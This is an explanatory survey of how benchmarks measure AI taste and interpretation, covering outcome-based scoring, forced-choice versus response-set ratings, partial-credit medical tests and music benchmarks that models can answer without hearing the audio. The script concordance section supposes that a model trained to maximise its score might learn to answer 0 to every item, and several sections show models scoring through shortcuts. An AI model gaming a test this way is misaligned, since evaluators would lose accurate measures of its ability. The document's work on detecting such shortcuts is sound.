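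Sometimes a good choice leads to a better result later, so nobody has to judge the work itself. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) applies this idea to research. In each of eight machine-learning tasks, the model being tested decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a fixed second model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two per task, and the best attempt on each task became the standard.

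The score measures how much computing time good decisions save. If the expert takes 40 hours on a graphics processor to reach a result and the model takes 20, the model scores 2. In October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest of 20 models, at 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). GPT-4 scored 0.03.

A model can look quite different when measured by results than when measured against expert opinion. Claude Opus 5 did no better than guessing when Anthropic tested whether it could predict researchers' preferences between proposals. On four of Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks, it scored 1.12, about level with the best human attempts. This shows that a model's failure to predict experts' preferences is poor evidence that it will make bad research decisions. The researchers' preferences may still have been right, since the two tests cover different kinds of research.

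*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) makes explicit that this method requires an outcome measure, *U*. When a project could go two ways, both branches run to completion, and *U* turns the evidence from each into a number. The right choice is the branch with the higher number, so without *U* there is no right choice to compare with the model's. A model's taste is the share of these choices it gets right.

For software, *U* might be the number of tests a program passes. For two possible endings to a short story, someone has to decide what *U* should be. Using sales would reward popularity, and using a prize jury's verdict would again make expert opinion the answer key. People who disagree about taste would therefore disagree about *U*. Even in research, a measurable result covers only part of taste. Jaffe and Sherburn gave every participant a problem to solve, so they didn't test who could choose a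 problem worth solving. When they withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the scores of two models fell by about half or more, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant.

### What happens without a score

Defenders of measurement can reply that every score leaves something out. A mathematics score, for example, omits a great deal about mathematical ability. In *Are We Benchmarking the Wrong Thing?*, a Hugging Face forum discussion about a humour leaderboard, one participant writes that "Every benchmark score is a compression". The participant recommends stating exactly what each score measures and publishing several scores separately, because a writing assistant and a companion chatbot need different kinds of humour.

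This is a good reply to Wollheim, since a designer can label predictions as such. It also answers much of Goree and colleagues' criticism, provided the designer names the population. It is less effective against the worry about sameness, because developers can train a model to do well on several scores just as they can on one.

But developers who refuse to measure taste still optimise for users' votes, time spent and sales, all of which favour what pleases the most people. Gwern says developers neglect variety partly because it lacks benchmarks. They can also address the problem without a benchmark. By Gwern's account, the music generator Suno used to produce monotonous rhyming lyrics, and many of its keenest users wrote their own. The company decided this was a problem and trained a better lyrics model.

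## Does forcing a single choice distort the judgement?

Answer keys and predicted splits are usually based on data from people who had to pick exactly one option. Complaints about that format are older than language models. In January 2017 the American poet Sara Holbrook wrote in the *Huffington Post* that she couldn't answer the Texas state reading tests' questions about two of her own poems.

One of the poems, "Midnight", is about insomnia. Near the end the speaker is "flopping like a fish", and one test question was what this simile reveals. The options were that the speaker wants to be outside, cannot get comfortable, does not like fishing or might be having a dream. Holbrook chose the last three. A question about her other poem, "A Real Case", was whether the poet reveals the speaker's feelings "mainly" through their effect on others, memories, repeated words, or similes and metaphors.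 Holbrook could find all four in the poem and wanted an "all of the above" option. Practice material for the tests also included a question about what dividing "Midnight" into two stanzas allows the poet to do. The official answer was to contrast the speaker's feelings about weekends and Mondays. Holbrook had put the break there because she pauses at that point when reading the poem aloud, and none of the options mentioned a pause.

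The fish question is better than she says. Someone who flops about in bed like a fish is plainly uncomfortable, and her case for the fishing option is a joke about worms. The question about feelings is weaker, because all four options are arguably true and the word "mainly" means the reader has to rank them, which the poem may not support. Letting her tick several options wouldn't have helped with the stanza break question, because her own answer wasn't listed. Of the three questions, only the one about feelings shows a good reader losing marks because the test allowed one choice.

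### A tie can look like a split

A reader who finds a caption faintly amusing may think that either Yes or No is a reasonable answer to "Is this caption funny?" Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, use the term *rating indeterminacy* for cases where a single rater finds more than one rating of an item reasonable. This differs from disagreement between raters, although a caption can cause both. The paper is about how designers check judge models against human ratings, but its argument applies to any test that makes people or models pick one option.

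The alternative to forced choice is to ask raters to select every option they consider reasonable, which reveals their response set. A yes-or-no question has three possible response sets: only Yes, only No, and both. Guerdan and colleagues connect the two formats with the equation

O = Fθ

Here θ (theta) lists the share of raters who hold each response set, and O lists the share who give each answer when they must choose one. F is a table of probabilities that describes how raters get from a response set to a single answer. Someone who finds only Yes reasonable will answer Yes. Someone who accepts both answers has to break the tie, and if a share *f* of these people say Yes, the equation becomes

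O(Yes) = θ(only Yes) + f × θ(both)

Suppose 40% of human raters find only Yes reasonable, 20% find only No reasonable and 40% accept both. If a quarter of the last group answer Yes when forced to choose, 50% of all forced answers are Yes (0.40 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.50).

A designer compares two judge models with these raters, asking each model the question many times. One model has the same response sets as the raters but picks Yes 90% of the time when it accepts both answers. The other accepts only Yes in half the runs and only No in the other half.

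| | Only Yes | Only No | Both | Ties broken towards Yes | Forced answer is Yes | Accepts Yes as reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 40% | 20% | 40% | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| Yes-leaning model | 40% | 20% | 40% | 90% | 76% | 80% |
| Model without ties | 50% | 50% | 0% | none to break | 50% | 50% |

The Yes-leaning model is off by 26 points on forced answers, and the model without ties has no error. But the Yes-leaning model matches the raters exactly on which answers it accepts as reasonable, while the model without ties accepts Yes 30 points less often than the raters do and No 10 points less often. One measure that Guerdan and colleagues recommend adds up the squares of these gaps in accepted answers, which gives 0 for the Yes-leaning model and 0.3² + 0.1², or 0.10, for the model without ties.

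The mistake could mislead an editor who wants to keep every caption that at least 70% of readers would accept as funny. This caption meets that threshold, because 80% of the raters accept Yes. The Yes-leaning model would keep it, but the model without ties, which looked perfect, would reject it.

Soft labels, which record the share of people who chose each answer, do not solve this problem if each person had to choose only one. A 50/50 split could come from two camps with firm opinions, or from readers who all thought both answers were reasonable. The draft *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* proves that forced answers determine the response sets only if every possible response set has an option of its own. Asking more people the same forced question makes O more precise but leaves θ unknown. The problem would remain even if models broke ties as people do. The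 Yes-leaning model would then score as well as it deserves, but the model without ties would still look just as good.

Raters also make mistakes. To allow for this, Guerdan and colleagues distinguish the response set a rater would settle on after careful thought, θ*, from the one the rater reports. A second table of probabilities, E, describes the slips, so the equation becomes

O = F(Eθ*)

Suppose a quarter of the people who would accept both answers miss a pun in the caption and report that only No is reasonable. The share who accept both falls from 40% to 30%, and the share who accept only No rises from 20% to 30%. The share who answer Yes when forced to choose falls only slightly, from 50% to 47.5%. But the share who accept Yes falls from 80% to 70%, which is exactly the editor's threshold. Asking for response sets therefore removes the effect of tie-breaking, but it doesn't correct carelessness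 and can make its effects larger.

The model assumes that everyone who holds a given response set for an item breaks ties with the same probabilities. That is doubtful for humour, where some people say Yes to anything that makes them smile and others only to what makes them laugh aloud. The basic equation still holds if F describes the group's average. But an F measured on one group may be wrong for another, for example if undergraduates' tie-breaking habits are used to correct magazine editors' answers.

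### How much difference it made in experiments

In their published experiments, Guerdan and colleagues used 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models. They used different measures of agreement with people to choose the best judge model, then tested how well each chosen model did a practical job. In the worst case, judge models chosen using the usual forced-choice measures performed 31% worse than those chosen using response sets.

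The draft describes such an experiment, with eight models instead of nine. The practical tasks were filtering outputs, as the editor does with captions, and estimating how many outputs have some property, such as toxicity. The researchers asked each model each question ten times in both formats to see how it broke ties. They calculated how often a model that had given the negative answer, such as "not fluent", would also have accepted the positive one. For the fluency of summaries, this figure ranged from about 10% to 53% across models. In the caption example, it is 17% for the Yes-leaning model and 60% for the human raters, a gap of similar size.

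Forcing a single choice sometimes changed which model ranked first. On the fluency task, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, scored highest on one forced-choice measure, although Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. The draft reports that choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo increased the bias by 28 percentage points, even assuming that people never accepted both answers. But on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the model that scored highest on a forced-choice measure was also the best at the practical job.

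This evidence has two weaknesses. First, the existing datasets contained only people's forced answers, so the researchers had to simulate human response sets. They tried a range of assumptions about how often people accept both answers, based on what they had seen in the models. The experiments therefore show what happens if people and models break ties differently, but not how often this happens. Second, the practical tasks were defined in terms of response sets. A filter counted as correct if it kept the outputs that enough people would accept, rather than the ones they would choose. This definition is sensible for filtering toxic comments, but it favours response-set measures, and someone who only cares which answer people finally choose could reject it.

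The tasks were also quite different from aesthetic judgement. They covered relevance, fluency, coherence, factual consistency, toxicity and whether one sentence follows from another. The same arithmetic applies to captions and paintings, but the size of the distortion depends on how often readers accept more than one answer and how they choose between them, neither of which is known from these experiments. Multiple acceptable answers are probably more common in interpretation than in checking facts, because two readings of a story can both be true.

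### Other formats and what they cost

A designer who suspects that ties are common can change the format. For example, a reader of the passage about Madam Bæk's arrival in Copenhagen might be offered three interpretations of the "new Jerusalem": it hints at her death, it is gentle comedy, or it shows her disappointment with the city. The reader finds death and comedy equally reasonable and rejects disappointment.

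| Format | What this reader can answer | What the answer doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Death, or comedy | That the other reading is reasonable too |
| Forced choice with a tie option | "More than one" | Which readings |
| Select all that are reasonable | Death and comedy | Which is better, if either is |
| Best and worst | Death best, disappointment worst (or comedy best) | That death and comedy are tied |
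| Partial credit by expert votes | Death, or comedy | That the other is reasonable, though either may earn credit |
| Free response | Both, with reasons | Little, but someone has to grade it |

The easiest change is to add a tie option. For yes-or-no questions, Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a clearly defined Maybe and telling raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. Each of the three response sets (yes, no, or both) then has its own option, so raters don't have to break ties. This works less well with longer lists. Four options allow 15 response sets, and a single "more than one" option would lump 11 of them together. Raters may also choose Maybe because they don't understand the caption or don't care. Separate options for these reasons, like those in Goree and colleagues' photograph study, make it clearer why a rater didn't pick yes or no.

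Asking for every reasonable option gives the designer more information than any other format a program can score. But it takes more effort, because four options require four decisions instead of one, and Guerdan and colleagues expect this to raise the cost of human ratings. The instructions also have to define "reasonable", because some readers might tick anything the text doesn't contradict while others tick only what they would defend in an argument. If models are more generous than people, this will distort the comparison much as tie-breaking does under forced choice.

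The scoring must also penalise a model for ticking too many options. If a model earns full marks whenever it ticks the right reading, it can guarantee them by ticking every option. Comparing the share of people who accept each option with the model's share avoids this. In the caption example, a model that always accepted both Yes and No would have an error of 0.2² + 0.4², or 0.20, twice that of the model without ties.

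Designers who already have forced-choice answers can correct them by asking raters a small sample of the questions in both formats and estimating how they break ties. In the draft's simulations, 100 ratings collected in both formats worked almost as well as complete information. But in those simulations, raters broke ties the same way for every item in a task. With captions, raters might break ties in favour of puns and against jokes about death, and 100 ratings would be too few to estimate tie-breaking separately for each kind of joke.

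Asking for the best and the worst option is a compromise. With four options, the two answers settle five of the six possible comparisons, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown. The format still forces a reader to break a tie for first place, so it doesn't reveal the full response set, but it adds information about the bottom of the list. In the cartoon of the giant mugs, a reader may hesitate between the joke about milk and the joke about politeness, but should easily identify the craving for beef as the worst explanation. A model that names the politeness reading as the worst has made a mistake that an ordinary forced choice could miss. If several options are equally silly, though, they tie for worst, and a designer shouldn't score that choice.

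Free response is the only format in the table that would have let Holbrook say she put the stanza break where she pauses. It also avoids showing a model the answer, but it needs expert graders, as Hershcovich and colleagues' proposal does. A designer could base the options for a later multiple-choice test on free responses from a few readers, which would at least make it less likely that the best answer is missing.

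### Partial credit from expert votes

Medical schools have long used questions on which experts differ. In a script concordance test, the examinee reads a short case, considers a possible diagnosis or treatment, and then learns a new fact. *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a 63-year-old woman with weakness on her left side. The doctor is considering a brain abscess and then learns that she had dental work a month ago. The examinee rates how this affects the likelihood of an abscess on a scale from −2 (all but ruled out) to +2 (almost certain), where 0 means that the new fact makes no difference.

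A panel of experienced doctors takes the same test, each working alone, and their votes become the scoring key. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, explain the usual rule:

credit for an answer = votes for that answer / votes for the most popular answer

If 15 panel members choose −2, two choose −1 and one chooses 0, those answers score 1, 0.13 and 0.07 respectively, and any other answer scores 0. The recommended panel size for important examinations is at least 15, and having more than 20 members reportedly adds little benefit.

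The method keeps questions that an ordinary test would discard. In *Evaluation of Situational Judgment Tests in student selection in Indonesia*, for instance, the designers removed 176 of 588 items because fewer than 70% of respondents fell on the same side of the rating scale. Fournier and colleagues say that questions that divide the panel somewhat distinguish experienced doctors from inexperienced ones better than questions on which the panel is unanimous. Very large disagreements are noise. If the same is true of literature, an answer key restricted to clear cases would leave out the questions that best distinguish good readers from average ones.

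Partial credit seems well suited to interpretive tasks, but its weights depend on tie-breaking, just as forced answers do, because each panel member must still choose one reading. Suppose 20 scholars all think that the death reading and the comic reading of the Blixen passage are reasonable, and 15 of them choose death because they slightly prefer it. The comic reading then earns 5/15, or 0.33, although nobody on the panel considers it wrong. If panel members could tick every reasonable reading, both would get 20 votes and full credit.

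Custers (2018) notes in *The script concordance test* that an examinee who sides with a minority of experts loses points, and sometimes the minority knows more. For example, a Blixen specialist might be the only panel member to recognise an allusion. This loss is hard to avoid because the scoring rule always gives the most points to the panel's most popular answer.

Examinees can also exploit the scoring. Lubarsky and colleagues calculated what someone would score on three real tests by answering 0 to everything:

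| Test | Average examinee | Always answering 0 | Answering at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation oncology | 59.3 | 52.2 | 35.8 |
| Neurology | 67.9 | 53.2 | 35.9 |
| General surgery | 68.1 | 51.7 | 42.6 |

On the radiation oncology test, someone who always answered 0 would have scored slightly higher than the average medical student, who scored 51.6. The researchers found no sign that real examinees did this, but a model trained to maximise its score might well learn to. On a five-point scale for photo quality, the equivalent would be to answer 3 every time.

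The remedy was to remove most of the questions whose most popular answer was 0. Reducing their share of the radiation oncology test from 24% to under 7% lowered the score for always answering 0 to two standard deviations below the average, a common threshold for failing. But it also made the test worse at checking whether doctors can recognise irrelevant information. An aesthetics test that dropped every middling photograph would have a similar weakness, since recognising mediocre work is part of good judgement.

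McCoy and colleagues gave language models this kind of test in *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* (2025), using 750 questions from ten medical datasets. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 63.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 58.8%, OpenAI's o1-preview 58.5% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 54.4%. The models matched or beat medical students on several of the tests but did not match senior residents or fully qualified specialists. Gemini's score is close to what always answering 0 earned on the three tests above, although the questions may not be comparable. The models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

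o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o, even though OpenAI had trained it to reason at length. AusDoc's *AI can’t beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* attributes the models' weak results to overconfidence. Tests that give partial credit may show that a model tends to overstate the evidence, which a test with only clear cases would miss.

Designers can easily lose this idea when they adapt the format. *ER-Reason* (2025), a benchmark based on emergency-room notes, uses questions in the style of the script concordance test, but it scores models against a consensus, as a conventional answer key would. Two doctors answered each step independently, and another settled their disagreements.

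### When forced choice does no harm

If nearly everyone accepts only one option, there are no ties to break, so forcing a choice loses no information. This is true of matching a caption to its *New Yorker* cartoon, and of most comparisons between a good poem and a deliberately spoiled copy.

Forced choice is also the right format when the real decision allows only one choice. An editor with space for one caption has to pick one even when two seem equally good, so a model meant to predict the editor's decision should be tested on whether it predicts that pick.

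Ties do limited damage to an answer key if the person who wrote the key broke them at random. For example, a test might have 100 questions about poems, 60 with one reasonable reading among the options and 40 with two. A model that always picks a reasonable reading will score 80 on average, because it matches the key on half of the 40. A worse model that picks an unreasonable reading a tenth of the time will average 72. Both scores understate how often the models pick a reasonable reading, but the better model still ranks first.

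This changes if whoever wrote the key has a consistent preference. Suppose they chose a solemn reading over an equally reasonable comic one on all 40 questions. A model that has learned to prefer solemn readings can score 100. One that prefers comic readings will score 60, lower than the model that makes real mistakes, even though all its answers are reasonable. Guessing strategies and position bias (a tendency to choose an option because of where it appears in the list) can also distort scores, but they would do so even if every question had one reasonable answer.

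### An experiment with captions

To find out how much forced choice distorts judgements of humour, researchers would need to collect real response sets instead of simulating them. They could have 40 readers judge each of 100 captions, including a few that are obviously good or bad. Half the readers would first answer Yes or No to "Is this caption funny?", while the others would say which of the two answers they considered reasonable. A week or two later, the groups would swap questions. The delay and the reversed order would make people less likely to simply repeat their first answer.

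This would produce 4,000 pairs of answers. If readers accepted both Yes and No in a quarter of them, the researchers would have 1,000 observations of how people break ties, enough to measure the overall tendency to within roughly three percentage points, or somewhat more because the same readers would judge many captions. Asking some readers the response-set question twice would show how often they contradict themselves, which gives a rough error rate.

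The researchers would put both questions to several current models and rank the models by each kind of agreement with people. In simulations from the draft by Guerdan and colleagues, comparing the full split of forced answers did nearly as well as comparing response sets until about 20% to 30% of the people who gave the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. So if fewer than 20% of the readers who said No to a caption would also have accepted Yes, response sets would probably not be worth the extra expense.

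If the two rankings differed, the experiment would need a way to decide which was better without using either format. Each model could choose ten captions from a new batch, and editors could say which list they would rather print from, without knowing which model had made it. Response sets would be the better format if they predicted the editors' choices more accurately than forced answers did. The same design would work for paintings, with several interpretations of each picture in place of Yes and No.

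## Do multiple-choice scores show perception or test-taking? Evidence from music

A respondent who knows how people write tests can often guess the right option, even when a question has only one reasonable answer. Music benchmarks are useful for measuring this effect because a tester can ask the same questions without the recording and see how much of the score remains.

### What music benchmarks ask

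Most questions in these benchmarks concern facts about a recording. For *HumMusQA* (Weck, Puentes and colleagues, 2026), three music theory experts wrote 320 questions about 108 tracks and published 32 of the questions as samples. About 24 of the samples require a factual answer and about seven require an interpretation. None is about whether the music is good, and the closest is about improving the sound of the drums.

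| Kind of question | Sample | Options (keyed answer first) |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Which instrument plays the lead sound in the introduction? | Muted trombone, trumpet, tuba, saxophone |
| Fact | On which beats does the drummer play the kick drum? (shortened) | One and between two and three, two and four, one and three, two and three |
| Interpretation | What is the singer pursuing with her tone? | Sensuality, power, loudness, detachment |
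| Interpretation | Where would you imagine this song being played? | Night club, children's party, romantic dinner, after exercising |
| Closest to evaluation | What would you add to the drums to make them more present? | Compressor, equaliser, duplicate track, playing in mono |

The answer to the trombone question is in the recording. The answer to the drum question is less clear, since a sound engineer could defend an equaliser as well as a compressor. *MusicTwins* (2026) notes that benchmarks like this one don't test whether a model can reproduce a particular listener's responses or interpretations. Scores on them are mainly evidence about hearing, which is necessary for appreciating music but only part of it.

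### Answering without the music

In 2025 the leading benchmark of this kind was *MuChoMusic* (Weck, Manco and colleagues, 2024), which has 1,187 questions about 644 tracks. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the questions from descriptions of the tracks written by people. Each question has three wrong options. One is relevant to the question but false of the track, one is true of the track but irrelevant to the question, and one is neither true nor relevant.

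To check the questions, 222 people listened to the tracks and ticked every option they thought correct, in effect reporting their response sets. Weck and colleagues used the ticks only to filter questions, dropping any for which fewer than half the listeners ticked the intended answer or more than half ticked a distractor. A distractor that two in five listeners ticked could therefore stay in the test and count as wrong.

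The best of the five models tested, Alibaba's Qwen-Audio, scored 51.4%, compared with 25% for guessing. In *Are You Really Listening?*, Zang, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) gave the same questions to 11 text-only models and told them to guess. Eight scored above 50%, and the best scored 56.4%, higher than Qwen-Audio. One audio model, OpenMU, did worse than Llama 3 8B, the text-only model its developers built it from.

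One question was which instrument begins the piece, and the options were "synthesizer", "rueful tune", "acoustic guitar" and "vocals". Llama 3.1 70B, a text-only model, rejected "rueful tune" because it isn't an instrument. It then correctly chose "acoustic guitar" because folk, rock and pop songs often begin with one.

Another question asked for a track's genre and offered "acoustic folk", "techno", "indie folk" and "features acoustic guitars". The last option is a true description of the track rather than a genre, so it gives away what the music sounds like. Ten of the 11 text-only models chose indie folk, the answer marked correct. The other, Gemma 2B, chose acoustic folk and got no credit, although that may describe the track just as well.

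These results show that a score of about 50% on MuChoMusic is not evidence that a model perceives the music, but they don't prove that audio models can't. Weck and colleagues had already suspected a problem, because replacing the recordings with noise or other tracks made only two of their five models do significantly worse.

Later work found the same pattern in other tests. In *Don't CLAP* (2026), Qwen2-Audio chose which of two captions matched a piece of music. It was right 64.4% of the time from the captions alone and 68.1% with the music. When the captions were about which instrument had the lead role, adding the music corrected only 42% of its wrong guesses. *What Does LALM Post-training Learn?* (2026) examined the extra training that developers give audio models. Scores on two general audio benchmarks rose even when the researchers trained the models on silence, and the gains largely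 disappeared when they removed the answer options from the test.

### Distractors that require listening

Zang and colleagues repaired MuChoMusic with a method they call RUListening, which keeps the recordings, questions and right answers but replaces the distractors. For each question, they gave the language model DeepSeek-V3 a description of the track and told it to write a pool of wrong answers, usually 48, that were plausible but distinctly different from the right answer. A small text-only model, Qwen 2.5 7B, then compared the candidates, and the researchers kept the four it rated most likely to be right. They ran each question four times, leaving out a different distractor each time.

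They measured the result with a *perceptual index*:

PI = probability the text-only model gives to the distractors / probability it gives to all the options

A text-only model with no clues to the answer would spread its probability evenly over the four options, for an index of 0.75. The original MuChoMusic averaged 0.427, so Qwen assigned 57% of the probability to the right answer without hearing anything. The repaired version averaged 0.861, which leaves 14% for the right answer. That is below the 25% of an even spread, so the new distractors mislead a model that relies on text as well as removing clues.

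One question, for example, is what provides the rhythmic foundation of a rock track. The right answer is "quick drumming rhythm", and the original distractors were "vocal harmonies", "soulful melody" and "lyrical depth". Anyone could reject these without hearing the track. The replacements include "walking bass line" and "tambourine shuffle". The index for this question rose from 0.054 to 0.968.

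On the repaired test, text-only models scored about as well as guessing, and audio models fell to about that level or lower when given noise instead of music. In September 2025, the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* reported scores on this test of 52.0% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni, 49.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 36.1% for GPT-4o Audio. A score of 52% on it is much better evidence of listening than 51.4% was on the original test.

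But a high perceptual index doesn't make a question good, because it only measures whether the wrong options *look* likely. DeepSeek-V3 wrote its distractors without hearing the tracks, and another one for the rock track, "bass drum quarter notes", could easily be true of a piece with quick drumming. New distractors also can't fix a bad question. Zang and colleagues found two questions whose official answer was "Not specified in the description", although the respondent sees no description, and 17 that mentioned where the music was recorded.

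### Expert questions, open answers and masked recordings

HumMusQA, published in March 2026, replaced machine-written questions with ones written by three experts, who answered one another's questions without seeing the answer key and revised them until nobody disagreed. Gemini 2.5 Flash still scored 42.7% from the text alone, compared with 55.9% with the music. On the roughly 55 hardest questions, the music made almost no difference (50.0% and 50.5%). One question is about which country a guitar part is typical of, with Brazil, Cuba, Argentina and Venezuela as the options. A model can guess Brazil without hearing the guitar, because bossa nova is famous.

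The best model, Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, scored 64.3% with the music and 46.2% with noise, so hearing the music added about 18 points. Weck, Puentes and colleagues also shuffled the options and asked each question four times. Qwen gave the same answer all four times on 67% of the questions, and Gemini did so on 35%.

Test designers can also replace multiple-choice questions with open ones. *Assessing Factual Music Comprehension in Large Audio Language Models* (Lin, Freeman and Thickstun, 2026) does this and uses a second model to extract the labels from each reply. If the correct label is "pop" and the reply is "pop/soft rock", the extracted labels are "pop" and "rock". Half of the extracted labels are correct (a precision of 0.5), and no correct label is missing (a recall of 1). F1, the usual way to combine the two, is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1), or about 0.67.

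Lin and colleagues tested nine models, including Gemini 3 Pro, on six kinds of label. Models did substantially better with the right recording than with a random one on every label except time signature. No model beat always answering 4/4 on time signature, which scored 0.869, or always answering "Beethoven" on the composer task. Open questions remove the clues in the options, but a model can still guess the most common answer. The tasks are also less factual than the paper's title suggests. Two of the labels are genre and mood, which Lin and colleagues count as facts because experts have agreed on them by convention.

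A model can also take a shortcut by recognising a famous recording and recalling facts about it. Liu and Tao (2026), in *MUB*, removed titles, artists and other identifiers from 500 recordings, but they acknowledge that a model could still recognise a song it has memorised. A model has to give each recording's tempo, key, time signature and sections, so nothing in the test calls for interpretation. Always answering 4/4 scores 98.4% on time signature, because 492 of the recordings are in 4/4. A simple audio-analysis program scores only 36.6%. Averaging accuracy over the three time signatures in the collection would lower the constant answer's score to 33%. As of October 2026, nobody had completed a comparison of language models on MUB.

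Newer models seem to be getting better at factual questions. In a test from *Music I Care About* (July 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.0% and the next best model 46.3%. But most of the differences between models came from questions that gave the music in symbolic form, such as notation, instead of as sound.

### Rating generated music

Developers use language models to rate the output of music generators. *What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For?* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested five open models as judges of 2,748 clips made by 31 generators. Fourteen music experts had rated the clips from 1 to 5 for musical quality and for how well they matched the text prompt. The table gives each judge's rank correlation with the experts' quality ratings. The last column shows how often the judge picked the same position after the researchers swapped the two clips, in a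 separate test of 600 pairs.

| Judge | With audio | Without audio | Same position after swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.31 | 0.04 | 25% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 78% |
| Music Flamingo | 0.21 | 0.05 | 99% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.13 | 0.03 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.11 | 0.01 | 69% |
| One expert against the others | 0.61 | | |

The models evidently used the audio, since their correlations almost vanished without it, but they still scored far below a single expert. But most of the experts' agreement reflected large differences in quality between generators. Among clips from the same generator, one expert's ratings correlated with the others' at only 0.25, while Qwen3-Omni's correlated with the experts' at 0.30. Its main weakness was ranking the generators, where its correlation was 0.36 and a single expert's was 0.98.

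Qwen3-Omni's 0.30 is not quite a sign of good taste either. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski separated the two expert ratings, the model's quality scores followed the ratings for prompt match (0.37) much more closely than those for musical quality (0.07). The model seems to have rated mostly how well a clip matched the prompt, even though it was asked how good the clip was.

The researchers also played each judge a clip that a different generator had made for the same prompt. All five judges' scores for matching the prompt followed the clip actually played, but only Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen3-Omni gave quality scores that clearly did.

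The results depended heavily on small changes to the instructions, and also on the choice of music. Music Flamingo's correlation with the experts ranged from 0.00 to 0.25 across three wordings of the quality question. On a second collection, of 2,399 generated songs, the judges' correlations with experts ranged from 0.27 to 0.67, and the four weaker judges ranked in a different order. These results don't show whether models in general can judge music, especially since the researchers tested only open models small enough to run on one workstation.

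### Do models share a taste in K-pop?

Researchers can study models' preferences without expert ratings by checking whether the models agree with one another. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Machine Taste*, did this with 373 songs and 278 music videos by 14 K-pop girl groups. Six audio models compared pairs of songs by the same group, and 28 versions of video models compared pairs of muted videos by the same group. Each model judged every pair in both orders, five times per order.

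The audio models' rankings of the 30 songs hardly agreed. The average rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.16, and the highest was 0.53. One model ranked "Next Level" by aespa fourth, while two others ranked it 27th.

To measure agreement among all the models at once, Wang and colleagues used Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical. It ranged from 0.14 to 0.43 for songs and from 0.47 to 0.77 for videos, depending on the group. These figures aren't directly comparable, because random rankings by *m* judges give a W of about 1/*m*, which is 0.17 for six judges but 0.04 for 28. The average correlation between two judges allows a fairer comparison:

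average correlation = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

This gives −0.04 to 0.31 for songs and 0.45 to 0.76 for videos, so the video models did agree much more. However, the 28 video models were not independent, because they came from five families and many were the same model with and without extended reasoning.

Low agreement about songs could mean that the models have different tastes, or that they barely respond to the music. A model that almost always picks the second song gives every song nearly the same number of points when each pair is judged in both orders, so chance variation determines its ranking. The smaller models that judged generated music often chose by position, which could explain part of the disagreement.

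High agreement about videos is also hard to interpret, because the models may notice the same qualities of choreography and camera work, or they may recognise famous videos and favour those. Wang and colleagues told the models not to identify the songs, but that doesn't remove what a model has memorised. For three groups, the researchers compared the video rankings with YouTube views about a week after release. The correlations were 0.66 for aespa, 0.41 for TWICE and 0.36 for IVE, and only the first remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Either explanation would produce these results. The average correlation between the song and video rankings was only 0.06.

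### The same faults outside music

In October 2026, researchers at the company Chance AI published an audit of their own pilot benchmark, TasteBench, in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). They had asked three experts to choose the better item in each of 250 pairs of visual designs, brand designs, books and technical work. The benchmark usually listed the better item first, so always choosing the first item scored 95.6%. Choosing by a telltale word in the filenames scored 91.2%, although a model could exploit that only if it saw the filenames.

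Wu and colleagues randomised the order of the items in each pair before testing five models, so position can't explain the models' scores. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 95.6%, the same as always choosing the first item in the original order. All five models, including the small Qwen3-VL-8B, chose correctly on every brand, book and technology pair. They differed only on the visual pairs, where they scored between 84% and 91%.

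The experts were also unanimous on 247 of the 250 pairs, which suggests that the pairs were too easy. The benchmark has a rule for excluding disputed pairs, but it couldn't have removed any. It drops a pair if fewer than 60% of the experts agree, and when three experts choose between two items, at least two always agree. With a larger panel the rule could remove pairs, but Wu and colleagues concede that it might then discard those on which tastes differ.

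### Checks to publish with a score

Designers can detect most of these faults without collecting any new human judgements. A benchmark for taste or interpretation should publish at least the following results beside its main scores:

| Check | What it revealed in the examples above |
|---|---|
| Remove the work, or substitute another one | Text-only models scored up to 56.4% on MuChoMusic |
| Score every constant answer | "Always the first item" scored 95.6% on TasteBench, and "always 4/4" scored 98.4% on MUB |
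| Shuffle the options and count changed answers | Gemini 2.5 Flash kept its answer on only 35% of HumMusQA |
| Reword the question | Music Flamingo's correlation with experts ranged from 0.00 to 0.25 |
| Guess from filenames and other labels | A filename cue scored 91.2% on TasteBench |
| Remove the options | Gains from extra training largely disappeared |
| Report each subject separately | Three of TasteBench's four subjects did not separate the models at all |

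*PianoBench* (November 2026), a music benchmark, already reports a score without music beside the scores with it. Its designers shuffled the options once and used that order for every model. That stops the right answer from always appearing in the same place, but it doesn't show how often a model would change its answer if the order changed.

A benchmark can pass every check in the table and still have a bad answer key. If the genre marked correct for a folk song is arbitrary, a model may base its answer on the audio, choose the same answer however the options are ordered, and still be marked wrong.

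### Distractors for questions of interpretation

The ideal distractor for a factual question about music seems plausible until you hear the recording, which plainly rules it out. For example, "trumpet" works well when the instrument is a muted trombone. Zang and colleagues were right to look for such options, because a question about instruments should be hard for a model that can't identify them by sound.

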